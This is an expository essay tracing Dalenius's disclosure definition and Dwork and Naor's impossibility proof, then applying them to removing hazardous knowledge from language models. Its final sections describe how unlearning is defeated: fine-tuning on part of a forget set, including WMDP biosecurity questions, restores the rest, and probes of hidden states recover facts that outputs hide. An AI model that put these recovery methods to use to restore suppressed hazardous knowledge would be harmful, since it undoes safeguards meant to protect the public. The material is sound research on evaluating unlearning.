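# Auxiliary information, Dalenius's impossibility result and the removal of knowledge from AI models

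## What Dalenius asked for, and what removing knowledge from a model means

Statistical disclosure control is the study of how to publish statistics about a population without revealing facts about its individual members. Government statisticians developed the field from the 1960s onwards, and in 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius formally defined the harm it tries to prevent. Computer scientists later proved that no useful publication can prevent that harm altogether. AI developers now face a similar problem when they try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more contagious, from a language model before releasing it. In both cases, someone wants to release an object computed from a large body of data, make it useful to the public, and promise that it reveals nothing about one protected matter.

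### What agencies publish, and what counts as disclosure

A statistical agency collects answers from people and businesses under a promise of confidentiality. It then publishes tabulations, which give counts and totals for groups, and sometimes microdata, which are individual records without the names. The 2010 US census produced about 150 billion statistics, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022). Many of them described single census blocks, which had 29 residents on average. US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied.

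Disclosure happens when published figures let a reader learn something about a particular person or firm. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), a US government study to which Dalenius contributed, shows how easily this can happen. In one of its tables, all 30 recipients of a certain benefit in a county are Black, so anyone who knows that a person there receives the benefit also knows that person's race. Another table gives the total sales of an industry with only one firm, so the total is that firm's sales. Sometimes the reader has to subtract. If five companies in an industry sold $200 million and the four in one branch of it sold $150 million, the fifth sold $50 million.

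The Census Bureau has tried this kind of arithmetic on its own 2010 tables. From a small portion of them, its staff reconstructed a record for every resident. Abowd and Hawes report that 91.8% of these records matched the confidential ones on location, sex, age (in bands from 22 upwards), race and ethnicity.

### Dalenius's definition

Dalenius began with a population and its frame, the part of the population that a survey can reach. An agency gathers data on the people in the frame and releases some statistics, S. Outsiders also have information about these people from elsewhere, which Dalenius called "extra-objective data" and which is now usually called auxiliary information. Dalenius counts it as a disclosure if the release of S lets someone determine D_k, the value of any characteristic D for person k, "more accurately than is possible without access to S".

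Dalenius's definition of disclosure covers any gain in accuracy about person k, however small, even if k took no part in the survey. Abowd and Hawes give the example of a study that enrolled 187,866 American men in 1952 and linked cigarettes to death from lung cancer. Someone who reads the study can now judge more accurately how likely a smoker born in 1990 is to die of the disease. By Dalenius's definition, that is a disclosure about the smoker, who was not alive when the researchers collected their data. Abowd and Hawes conclude that the definition is the wrong standard for an agency, because an agency following it would have to suppress the finding that smoking causes cancer. That is a good objection when the aim is to protect one person's record, but it has much less force when the aim is to protect general knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen.

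Dalenius did not think disclosure could be eliminated. He wrote that one might argue that "elimination of disclosure is possible only by elimination of statistics". *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) reads this as an immediate recognition that complete protection is impossible. He also called elimination "not operationally feasible", in a passage quoted in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017). The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology reprinted his definition with a warning that demanding zero risk would end a large proportion of the releases then being made.

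The absolute demand now named after Dalenius comes from a later paraphrase. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, credit him with the goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from access to a statistical database that they could not learn without access. "Dalenius's goal" is a convenient name for this, but Dalenius himself supplied the definition of disclosure and doubted that anyone could reach the goal.

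In practice, agencies have settled for keeping the risk of disclosure low. If inferring someone's answer with 99.99999% certainty counts as a disclosure, *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) asks whether 99% or 95% certainty does too, and concludes that the agency has to set the level itself. According to *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2023), most agencies have moved some way towards managing risk over the past fifty years, but most confidentiality laws still divide data into only two categories, identifiable and de-identified.

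### Adversary, simulator and auxiliary information

Cryptographers arrived at a very similar idea by asking what makes an encrypted message safe. Under the definition in Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), which cryptographers call semantic security, a message is safe if whatever one can efficiently compute about it from the ciphertext (its scrambled form), one can also efficiently compute without the ciphertext. This rules out partial leaks as well as complete ones. For example, Stony Brook University's course notes *Semantic Security* consider whether the last bit of the message is 0, or whether the message has twice as many 1s as 0s. Seeing the ciphertext should not make anyone better at guessing either fact.

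The definition compares two parties, as an example with benefit figures from the 1978 report shows. Suppose a state announces that the 36 recipients of a benefit receive $190 a month on average. A man knows that his neighbour is one of the 36, and he has read in the programme's rules that no payment may exceed $190. The average can equal the maximum only if everyone receives the maximum, so he now knows that his neighbour receives exactly $190.

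The man is the adversary, which in this literature means anyone who tries to obtain the protected information, whether or not they intend harm. His auxiliary information is what he already knew about the rules and about his neighbour. The simulator is an imagined copy of him who has the same auxiliary information but never sees the announcement. The simulator can conclude only that the payment is at most $190. The announcement gave away the difference between what the two men know. If the cap had been $192, the adversary would still have learned that his neighbour gets at least $120. Neither the rule book nor the average is harmful on its own.

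Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, counts simulation among the most fundamental notions of cryptography. The formal version, which Pan (2021), in *How To Simulate It*, sets out in lecture slides, writes X for the message, f(X) for the fact the adversary wants and h(X) for the auxiliary information. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if for every efficient adversary there is an efficient simulator such that

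Pr[adversary outputs f(X), given the ciphertext, the length of X and h(X)] < Pr[simulator outputs f(X), given the length of X and h(X)] + 1/p(n)

The security parameter n is roughly the length of the key, and p is any polynomial. The inequality must hold for all large enough n, so the advantage of seeing the ciphertext shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. Because h(X) appears on both sides, what the adversary already knew doesn't count toward this advantage.

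Dalenius's goal has the same form, with the database in place of the ciphertext. But a ciphertext only has to inform the person who holds the key, and it may look like noise to everyone else. Tschantz and colleagues point out that published statistics are meant to inform the public, and the adversary is a member of the public. Dwork and Naor's proof that no useful database can meet the goal relies on this difference.

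### How a model comes to hold knowledge

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Developers train it on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. At each step, the training procedure runs the model on a passage and adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that came next. Encoding some chemistry in the weights makes it easier to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, so after enough steps the weights encode some. The procedure doesn't store the textbook as a separate record, so nobody can delete a page of it from the weights the way a database administrator can delete a row.

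After this first stage, developers usually train the model further so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. This later training changes the model's behavior more than its stored knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites an experiment by Du and colleagues in which the places where models store facts stayed largely the same during this training, while the internal directions connected with refusing changed substantially. A model trained to decline a question therefore probably still stores the answer.

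Access to the weights also matters. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let users send in questions, which the company can monitor and block. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot take back published weights, just as a census bureau cannot take back a published table. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller collection of text they choose. Fine-tuning can undo refusals and add knowledge.

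### Data filtering and unlearning

One of the two ways to keep a subject out of a model's weights is data filtering, in which developers remove documents on that subject before training. They must know in advance what they want to exclude and find it in a collection too large for anyone to read. If they think of something later, they have to train again from the start, which *UCD* (2025) calls impractical at scale. They also may not control all the text. Hazardous knowledge often enters through web-scale training or fine-tuning by third parties, as *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes, and the original developer has limited power to filter in those cases.

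Unlearning changes a model that has already been trained. In the standard formulation, which *ConceptGuard* gives, developers split the training data into a forget set, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, which contains the rest. They then look for new weights that minimise the influence of the forget set while the model performs as well as before on the retain set and on general tasks. The performance requirement is necessary because a model with random weights would also be free of the forget set's influence. One of the oldest methods, gradient ascent, reverses the training updates on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting those texts.

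Some unlearning methods are intended to remove knowledge from a model, and others to suppress it. *SoK* (2025) puts gradient ascent in the first group and representation misdirection in the second, because misdirection controls the model's behaviour without clearing out the internal traces. *UCD* leaves the large model's weights unchanged. It trains one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, and uses the two to adjust the large model's output as it generates text. This can work for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it would offer very little with open weights, since anyone who downloads the large model can leave out the small ones. Even for methods that do alter the weights, *ConceptGuard* treats unlearning as "a candidate, not a settled solution", because recent work suggests that current methods may only obscure what they were meant to remove.

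### Deleting a record, or making a model ignorant

People use the word "removal" for two aims. The older aim is to delete particular data, such as a person's posts or a publisher's books. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most requests still target specific passages of text. Traditionally, removal succeeds if the model then behaves indistinguishably from one retrained without those passages. Suppose a woman described her illness on a forum and asks a company to remove the posts from its model. If a newspaper also reported the illness and the article stays in the training data, the model may continue to mention it. The deletion still succeeds by the traditional test, because a model retrained without her posts would mention the illness too.

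More recently, AI safety researchers have extended unlearning to harmful knowledge, where the aim is to make a model ignorant of a subject and the forget set is only a proxy for that subject. A developer could remove the influence of a thousand papers on making viruses more transmissible and still have a model that can infer much of their content from the virology textbooks in the retain set. This would pass the deletion test, but anyone worried about the virus would call it a failure. In their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find that reported results depend on how researchers construct the target, which data they retain and how they test for recovery. They add that evaluating the model alone is not enough to establish removal once it is part of a larger system with document search and memory, or once someone updates it.

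Deletion concerns how much difference certain data made. Differential privacy addresses a question of this kind by guaranteeing that any output is almost as likely whether or not one person's record was in the data. Ignorance is closer to Dalenius's goal, since it concerns what an outsider can find out by any route. In the language of semantic security, the promise would be that anything anyone can do on the subject with the model, they could also do without it. This would have to hold even for a trained microbiologist who already has half a protocol and the money to fine-tune the model on the rest of the literature. Can a developer, or anybody else, make that promise?

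## Why no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal

Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues tried to achieve Dalenius's goal without having read his paper. Dwork and Smith recount in *Differential Privacy for Statistics* (2009) that the work began in the summer of 2002, with the Census Bureau as the main example. The researchers started from semantic security and tried to prove that access to a database would not help an adversary compromise anyone's privacy, but they could not prove it for an adversary with arbitrary auxiliary information. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that this guarantee is impossible, and she and Moni Naor gave a fuller version of the proof in their 2010 paper.

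### The height parable

Suppose a person's exact height is a sensitive fact, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An adversary has heard that Terry Gross, the American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He looks up the average in the database, subtracts two inches and knows her height. The simulator has heard the same remark but cannot see the database, so he learns very little. Dwork and Smith also assume that nobody can feasibly learn the average in another way, such as by running a new study. If the adversary could find it in an encyclopaedia, the simulator could too, and access to the database would give the adversary no advantage.

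The adversary learns Terry Gross's height even if the database has no record of her. A blog post, *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015), gives a similar example with money. An official accidentally reveals that a resident's charitable gift was twice the average donation to a charity called Blue Angels. Blue Angels then publishes its total donations and number of donors, so anyone who heard the remark can work out the size of the gift. The resident had given to a different charity, so he could not have protected himself by staying out of the Blue Angels database. Cases like these led Dwork and her colleagues to differential privacy, which limits only the risk that comes from a person's own record.

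The agency or the charity could not solve the problem by adding noise to its averages or choosing better statistics. Dwork and Naor's theorem covers any method of releasing useful information, including an interactive service that answers queries, and almost any definition of a breach.

### The set-up

The proof begins with a probability distribution D over possible databases. D represents what everyone knows in advance. For example, it might reflect the fact that everyone in the database owns at least two pets. The actual database, DB, is one draw from D. The agency has a method, San (for "sanitize"), that turns DB into a release.

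The impossibility result requires the release to be useful, because an agency could protect everyone by publishing nothing or only random noise. Dwork and Naor represent usefulness by a utility vector w, a string of κ bits, each answering a yes-or-no question about the raw data. Users should be able to learn all or most of w from the release, but should not be able to predict it without the release.

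The breach y is also a string of bits, such as a code for someone's diagnosis. A checking procedure, C, takes D, DB and a string, and decides whether the string counts as a breach. The theorem holds for any C that meets two conditions. Someone who knows only D should find it hard to produce a breach, since otherwise there would be no secret to protect. Someone who has the whole database should be able to find one, since otherwise the agency could safely publish everything.

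The auxiliary information is a message z produced by a procedure with full access to the database, which Dwork and Naor call the auxiliary information generator. For example, z could be a leak from an insider at the agency. Both the adversary and the simulator receive z, but only the adversary sees the release. Each then proposes a string and wins if C accepts it. To meet Dalenius's goal, the agency would need a release that makes the adversary no more likely to win than the simulator, whatever z contains.

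### A twelve-bit example

Suppose a release answers 12 yes-or-no questions about a town, and every pattern of answers was equally likely beforehand, so w is 12 random bits. The database also holds the diagnosis of a resident called Maria, stored as a four-bit code for one of 16 equally likely conditions. Her diagnosis is independent of the 12 answers. The breach y is her code.

Suppose w is 1011 0010 0111 and y is 0110. The insider takes the first four bits of w, 1011, as a string r and combines r with y using XOR (written ⊕), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is 1101. The insider's message is that XORing the first four published answers with 1101 gives Maria's code.

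The adversary does this and gets 0110. XOR undoes itself, so the method works for any values of w and y, and the adversary wins with probability 1. The simulator doesn't know the first four answers. For each of the 16 possible codes, exactly one value of r would have produced 1101, and all 16 values of r were equally likely. The message therefore leaves every code as likely as before, and the simulator's chance is 1/16. Someone with the release but not the message also has a 1/16 chance, so both are needed to do better than guessing Maria's diagnosis at random. The gap between the adversary's chance and the simulator's is 1 − 1/16, or 0.9375.

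Cryptographers call r a one-time pad, a random string, as long as the message, that a sender and a receiver share and use only once. Normally they must first exchange the pad securely. Here the adversary gets it from the statistics the agency publishes.

### From twelve random bits to real statistics

Real statistics are harder for the insider to use, because some patterns of answers are much more likely than others and the answers may be correlated with the secret. For example, a table of illnesses by age group gives some information about everyone in it. The insider still needs a pad that looks random even to someone who knows y.

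Dwork and Naor measure how hard w is to guess by its min-entropy:

H∞(W) = −log₂(probability of the most likely value of w)

For 12 random bits, every value has probability 1/4,096, so the min-entropy is 12 bits. If one pattern had probability 1/4 and the other 4,095 shared the rest equally, the min-entropy would be only 2 bits, because guessing that pattern would succeed a quarter of the time. The Shannon entropy, which averages over all outcomes, would still be nearly 10 bits. Min-entropy is the right measure for a pad because the simulator will guess the most likely value.

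The proof assumes that w has a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ + Υ bits, where ℓ is the length of the breach and Υ is a safety margin. The pad uses ℓ of these bits, and another 2ℓ allow for correlation between w and y. Dwork and Naor show that w keeps at least ℓ + Υ bits of min-entropy for someone who knows y, except in at most a 2^−ℓ fraction of cases. If the exceptions were more common, someone with no access to anything could guess y at random, with probability 2^−ℓ of being right, and then guess the most likely w for that y. In the exceptional cases, this second guess would be right with probability above 2^−(ℓ+Υ). The overall chance of guessing w would then exceed the product of the three probabilities, 2^−(3ℓ+Υ), which the min-entropy assumption rules out.

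The insider then makes a pad from w with a randomness extractor, a function that turns a long, unevenly random string into a shorter one that is almost uniform. Taking the first ℓ bits of w may not work, because those could be the answers that everyone can predict. The insider picks a random seed s and computes r = Ext(w, s), which has ℓ bits. In one standard construction, s specifies a hash function from a suitable family, and r is the hash of w. Even for someone who knows s, r is within a statistical distance ε of uniform, so the insider can send s openly. Extraction loses 2 log₂(1/ε) bits of min-entropy, which the margin Υ has to cover.

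The insider's message is z = (s, y ⊕ r). The adversary learns w from the release, computes r from w and s, and XORs r with the second part of the message to get y. The simulator sees a random seed and a second string that looks random whatever y is. Anyone could produce a message like that by tossing coins, so receiving it hardly helps. Dwork and Naor conclude that

Pr[adversary wins, given D, the release and z] − Pr[simulator wins, given D and z] ≥ 1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ)

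Each of the four terms is the probability of something that could spoil the attack or help the simulator:

- γ is the largest chance that the database contains no breach of length ℓ, in which case the insider has nothing to send.
- μ is the largest chance that anyone can win with the release but without z. It is small if the release protects people against an adversary who has no auxiliary information. The simulator's chance without z can't be higher, because having a release never forces anyone to use it.
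- ε is the distance between the pad and a perfectly uniform string.
- 2^−ℓ covers the cases in which y gives away too much about w.

All four can be small at once. Suppose the breach is 20 bits long, enough to pick out one possibility in a million, and ε is 0.001. The margin Υ is then about 20 bits, so w needs about 80 bits of min-entropy, as much as 80 tosses of a fair coin. The gap is at least 0.998 − γ − μ.

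In Maria's case ℓ is 4 and Υ can be 0, so the theorem requires 12 bits of min-entropy, which is exactly what w has. She always has a diagnosis, so γ is 0, and the pad is uniform, so ε is 0. Both μ and 2^−ℓ are 1/16, so the bound is 1 − 2/16, or 0.875, while the actual gap is 0.9375. The bound is lower because it allows for a correlation between the answers and the secret, and there is none here. Dwork assumed in 2006 that w keeps at least ℓ bits of min-entropy whatever the breach is. Her bound had no 2^−ℓ term, and for Maria it gives the exact gap.

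The attack depends on the release having more entropy than the secret. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, call this condition indispensable to the proof, because the insider must extract enough randomness from the useful answers to mask the secret. If readers learn only one unpredictable bit from a release, the insider can use it to hide one bit of a 20-bit code, but not the whole code.

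### Noisy answers

An agency might try to stop the attack by adding noise, for example by flipping one of the 12 answers at random before publishing them. The insider doesn't know which answer will be flipped, and so can't tell which pad the adversary will compute. Hashing makes the insider's problem worse, since two strings that differ in a single bit usually have quite different hashes.

Dwork and Naor solve this with a fuzzy extractor, which cryptographers developed to get reliable keys from measurements that vary slightly each time, such as fingerprints. It produces the pad and a public string p. Anyone who has p and a nearly correct copy of w can recover the exact pad.

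The insider can do this for Maria with a simple error-correcting code that repeats each bit three times. The insider picks a random pad r, say 1100, and encodes it as 111 111 000 000. XORing this with the true answers, 101 100 100 111, gives p = 010 011 100 111. The message consists of p and y ⊕ r, which is 1010. Suppose the agency flips the eighth answer and publishes 101 100 110 111. The adversary XORs the release with p and gets 111 111 010 000. Taking the majority in each group of three gives 1100, and XORing that with 1010 gives 0110, Maria's code. The simulator has p, but p is consistent with all 16 pads and makes none of them more likely, so its chance of guessing Maria's code is still 1/16.

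Maria's insider can safely compute p from the true answers because they are unrelated to her diagnosis. In general, w may be correlated with the secret, in which case p alone might cause a breach. Dwork and Naor's insider therefore runs the agency's method privately to get a noisy copy of w, and computes p from that copy. Any user of the release could have done the same, so p alone leads to a breach with probability at most μ. If every noisy copy differs from w in at most κ/c places, for some constant c, then the insider's copy and the adversary's copy differ in at most 2κ/c places, and the fuzzy extractor has to tolerate that many errors. The noisy answers need more min-entropy than before (3ℓ bits plus the length of p), but the bound on the gap is the same.

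So an agency can defeat the attack with noise only by adding so much that readers no longer get a good approximation to w. It can't count on the adversary lacking computing power either. Dwork and Naor point out that once the insider has found a breach, the rest of the attack takes little more computation than ordinary use of the release.

### The insider writes after the agency has chosen

In the theorem, the agency chooses its method of release first, and the insider then writes z knowing both that method and the actual database. For any method of release and any definition of a breach, there is an insider's procedure and an adversary that achieve the gap against every simulator, for every distribution D that meets the conditions.

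If the insider had to write first, the agency could work around the message. Suppose the agency learned that Maria's insider had used the first four answers as the pad. It could publish only the other eight, and the message 1101 would be useless. The release would still be useful, but another insider could now use four of the remaining eight answers as a pad. For a particular piece of auxiliary information, the agency may be able to find a release that is both safe and useful. But for every release useful enough to meet the theorem's conditions, there is some auxiliary information that makes it unsafe.

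A real agency is usually in a weaker position because it rarely knows what its readers already know, and newspapers, companies and other agencies keep publishing information that readers can combine with its tables.

### Why encryption escapes

Semantic security has the same form as Dalenius's goal, but encryption schemes can achieve it under standard assumptions about which computations are hard. Dwork and Naor attribute the difference to the key, which the recipient of a message has and an eavesdropper lacks. Nothing separates the user of published statistics from the adversary, and they may be the same person.

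Suppose the agency encrypts its 12 answers and sends them to a ministry, while the insider tells everyone to XOR the first four answers with 1101. The ministry can decrypt the answers and work out Maria's diagnosis. An eavesdropper with the ciphertext and the insider's message can't work it out, because the ciphertext doesn't reveal the first four answers.

To use the ciphertext as a pad, the insider would have to know in advance which ciphertext the eavesdropper will see. Dwork notes that knowing the message gives no information about the ciphertext, even if the only possible messages are 0 and 1. With a database, an insider who knows the data also knows most of what a reader will learn from the release. The insider and the adversary can use that shared knowledge as a secret key, which nobody without access to the release has.

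### Two shorter arguments

Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, prove a weaker result without cryptography. Take any sensitive claim, such as "Maria has diabetes", and any output the agency might publish, such as an average age of 36. The auxiliary information is that either the average is not 36 or Maria has diabetes. If the agency publishes 36, anyone with this hint learns that she has diabetes. The argument requires that the output was not certain beforehand and that no output would settle the claim by itself. An output that did settle it would be a disclosure even without a hint.

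Their result is weaker because it does not limit what the simulator gets from the hint. Suppose Maria has a 10% chance of having diabetes, independent of the average. If the average had a 20% chance of being 36, the hint alone would raise the probability that she has diabetes to about 12%, and the release would then raise it to 100%. If the average had a 90% chance of being 36, the hint alone would raise the probability to about 53%, so much of the increase would come before the release. Dwork and Naor rule out this second case by requiring that w be hard to predict.

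In 2011 Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved the no-free-lunch theorem for data privacy, which replaces the insider with an adversary who may hold any beliefs about the database. The argument is simplest for a release without noise. If the release is of any use, at least two possible databases lead to different releases. Suppose the answer to some sensitive yes-or-no question also differs between these two databases, and the adversary is sure the real one is one of them but thinks each equally likely. He has a 50% chance of guessing the answer before the release and is certain of it afterwards. If the answer is the same in both databases, take a third in which it is different. Its release can't match both of the others, so it differs from at least one of them, and the same argument works for that pair.

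To protect people against every possible set of beliefs, the agency would have to produce almost the same distribution of outputs from every possible database. Kifer and Machanavajjhala call this requirement free-lunch privacy. In Saeidian and colleagues' formulation, the probability of any output under one database may be at most a fixed multiple of its probability under any other. If that multiple were 1.1, an agency counting cancer patients would have to publish any given figure with nearly the same probability whether nobody in the database had cancer or everybody did.

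Saeidian and colleagues stress that the two theorems are conceptually different. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's theorem requires considering adversaries with every possible belief, including very odd ones. Dwork and Naor's theorem holds even if everyone starts with the same publicly known distribution, because the harm comes from the insider's message. Maria's case connects the two theorems. Someone who has heard the message believes something odd about the town, that Maria's code always equals the first four answers XORed with 1101. Kifer and Machanavajjhala allow adversaries to start with such beliefs, and Dwork and Naor show how an ordinary person could acquire one from a message that is harmless by itself.

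### Is the adversary too contrived?

Anyone is unlikely to leak a diagnosis by XORing it with a hash of a statistical table, since an insider who wanted to expose Maria could simply tell people what she has. Dwork and Naor themselves describe their construction as "a single, arguably contrived, adversary", and they add that the result is no reason to abandon the study of disclosure limitation. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often harmful auxiliary information exists or how many people have it, so an agency can't use it to work out how risky a particular table is.

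Ordinary auxiliary information can still do damage. The man who worked out his neighbour's benefit from a published average needed only the programme's rule book. Dwork and Smith, who also call the height parable contrived, point to attacks on the records of an American health insurer and on film ratings that Netflix released for a competition. Both were linkage attacks, in which people matched records without names to information from other sources. These attacks are much better evidence of practical risk than the theorem, but they don't show whether a more careful release would have been safe against everyone.

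The theorem settles that question because Dalenius's goal covers every adversary, so a single counterexample, even a strange one, refutes it. Dwork and Naor write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself" and conclude that any discussion of disclosure limitation has to deal with auxiliary information. An agency can't truthfully promise that a useful release adds nothing to what anyone could learn, but it can make a promise that depends on what the adversary knows, or compare the adversary with something other than a simulator with no access to the database. Datta and colleagues agree that the adversary is not very realistic, but observe that the result still made researchers give up looking for methods that prevent disclosure in all cases.

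Saeidian and colleagues accept the theorem but question whether all the disclosures it covers are breaches. They propose that an agency may reveal features of the data with low min-entropy, which an analyst who knew the true distribution could already predict, but should protect those with high min-entropy. They prove that if the leakage from a release, by their measure, is at most ε, then no adversary who starts out regarding every database as possible will become certain of any feature with more than ε of min-entropy. On this view, publishing an accurate average height for Lithuanian women does not violate Terry Gross's privacy, because someone who knew the distribution of women's heights could have worked out her height from the remark alone. This view is reasonable for averages over large populations, which hardly change from one sample to the next. But the adversary in the parable did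 not know the distribution, and he still learns her height from the release.

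## When a fact counts as absent from a model's weights

In Dwork and Naor's proof, the harm comes from combining a release with outside information. A developer might try a narrower promise that covers only what the weights contain. Deeb and Roger (2024) give the strictest version in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They treat a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same had the fact been different.

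### Zero mutual information

Their example is the year the World Health Organization began, 1948. In an imagined second history, it began in 1949, every document in the training data gives that year, and the developer trains and unlearns in the same way. Training involves chance, so the two histories would not produce identical weights. But if unlearning removed the fact, someone who received one set of weights could do no better than a random guess at which history it came from.

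Deeb and Roger write Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning procedure. The procedure fully removes the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. With W for the weights after unlearning, it is

I(W; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | W)

where H(Y) is the Shannon entropy of the answer, and H(Y | W) is the average entropy left for someone who has studied the weights. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely, H(Y) is 1 bit. Weights that settle the year leave no uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Suppose instead that an expert could work out the year from the weights with 90% reliability. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, and the mutual information would be 0.53 bits. At 60% reliability it would be about 0.03 bits, and it reaches zero only when the expert does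 no better than a coin.

This is stricter than semantic security, which protects a message only against efficient adversaries. A long message encrypted with a short key shares a lot of mutual information with its ciphertext, because someone with unlimited time could try every key. Deeb and Roger accept that making the information hard to reach could be enough for safety, but they prefer removal because developers have overestimated how hard their models are to break.

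The definition is lenient in another respect, because it covers only the weights, not the weights combined with other information. The 12 published answers in Maria's town and the insider's message each have zero mutual information with her diagnosis, but together they determine it.

Deeb and Roger limit the definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. A model can use a rough idea of what the World Health Organization is to rule out that it began a million years ago, without storing the founding date. Choosing correctly between 1948 and 1949 requires the specific date.

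### Recovering some facts by teaching others

Nobody can compute this mutual information for a large model, because that would take many training runs under each history and a way to read everything the weights encode. Deeb and Roger instead use an attack to look for leftover information. They start with a list of independent facts, such as that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980, and apply unlearning to the whole list. They then let the attacker fine-tune the model on a random part of the list, and test the model on the rest.

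Learning when Pac-Man came out does not help anyone guess when Juan Carlos took the throne. So if training a model on some of these facts raises its accuracy on the others, it must still have held the others. The attack works when unlearning has given the model a general tendency to avoid such answers, because training on some of the answers can reverse that tendency for all of them.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The facts came from four sources:

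- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, grouped into subjects with little in common
- questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge
- random birth years for invented people

Each source supplied five splits of 157 questions, four for the attacker to train on and one for testing. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that a method would have to remove more than one wording of a fact. They tried representation misdirection, training on wrong answers, and a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set. They considered settings at which the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material.

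For facts the model learned in its original training, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Even when unlearning by representation misdirection was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, the attack restored high accuracy on the historical years.

The invented birth years gave a different result. The model had never seen them, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to it by fine-tuning. After unlearning, the attack recovered most of them when the method was representation misdirection, but with the other two methods it recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, not far above guessing among four options. An earlier version of the paper had reported recovery here too, but its data contained some duplicate names by mistake. Removing them after a reviewer asked about duplicates changed the result.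 Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and so is easy to reverse. They had only one dataset of this kind, but if they are right, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

A model that had never learned any of those birth years reached at most 31.2% on the test split after the attack trained it on the other four splits, so the attack was not simply teaching the answers.

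The test can prove that information remains but not that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, in which case fine-tuning on some facts might not expose the others. They built a model to see whether finer-grained hiding would defeat this attack. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to make it forget some of the years and keep the rest. It then scored 35% on the forgotten years and 82% on the others. The information had to be in the first half, which the unlearning had not changed, and the attack raised the score on the forgotten years to 83%. Deeb and Roger are unsure how well this result applies to hiding that arises without such a setup.

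### Searching the hidden states

A model can answer questions about a fact wrongly without having lost it. Some unlearning methods, for example, teach the model false alternatives, which Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, call adding knowledge instead of removing it. They found that this kind of unlearning often fails when models are tested with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A model might name the wrong birthplace for the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, yet pick Rantzau when the choices include it. The false facts can also spread to other answers. One model placed Rantzau, a German village, in the state of New York.

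Sun and colleagues' own method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the choices, and the trained model declined 92.72% of open questions about the people it was supposed to forget. But declining is still a kind of answer, and Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model's answers can reveal nothing about a secret that is present one step earlier.

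Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next. The model uses the final hidden state R to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. Suppose moving R in a certain direction adds the same amount to every score. The model could then encode a secret S in how far R lies along that direction, and none of its answers would depend on it.

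Their theorem has two bounds, which hold if the noise along the direction is Gaussian and unrelated to the secret or the text:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

In these bounds, μ is the part of the position along the direction that depends on the secret, and N is its entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance if μ follows a bell curve. The noise has variance τ². Z is the next word, C is the text so far, and ε measures how unevenly a movement along the direction changes the scores. If N is three times τ², the hidden state holds at least ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit, about the secret. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about it. Because the first bound depends on the earlier layers and the second on the final step, training can bring the second to zero without changing the first.

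This proves that such a model is possible, and experiments suggest that unlearning often produces something like it. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output stage on the hidden states of each layer, using 80% of the questions about removed material, and tested it on the other 20%. One question was about the year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, and the correct answer was 2005. After three different unlearning methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the new output stage, attached to a late layer, gave 2005 for all three.

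Hidden states come from the prompt and the weights, so an answer found in them but not in the prompt must have come from the weights. But training and test questions are less separate here than in Deeb and Roger's experiment. One forget set, from the TOFU benchmark, has 400 questions about just 20 invented authors, so a training question may help with a test question about the same author.

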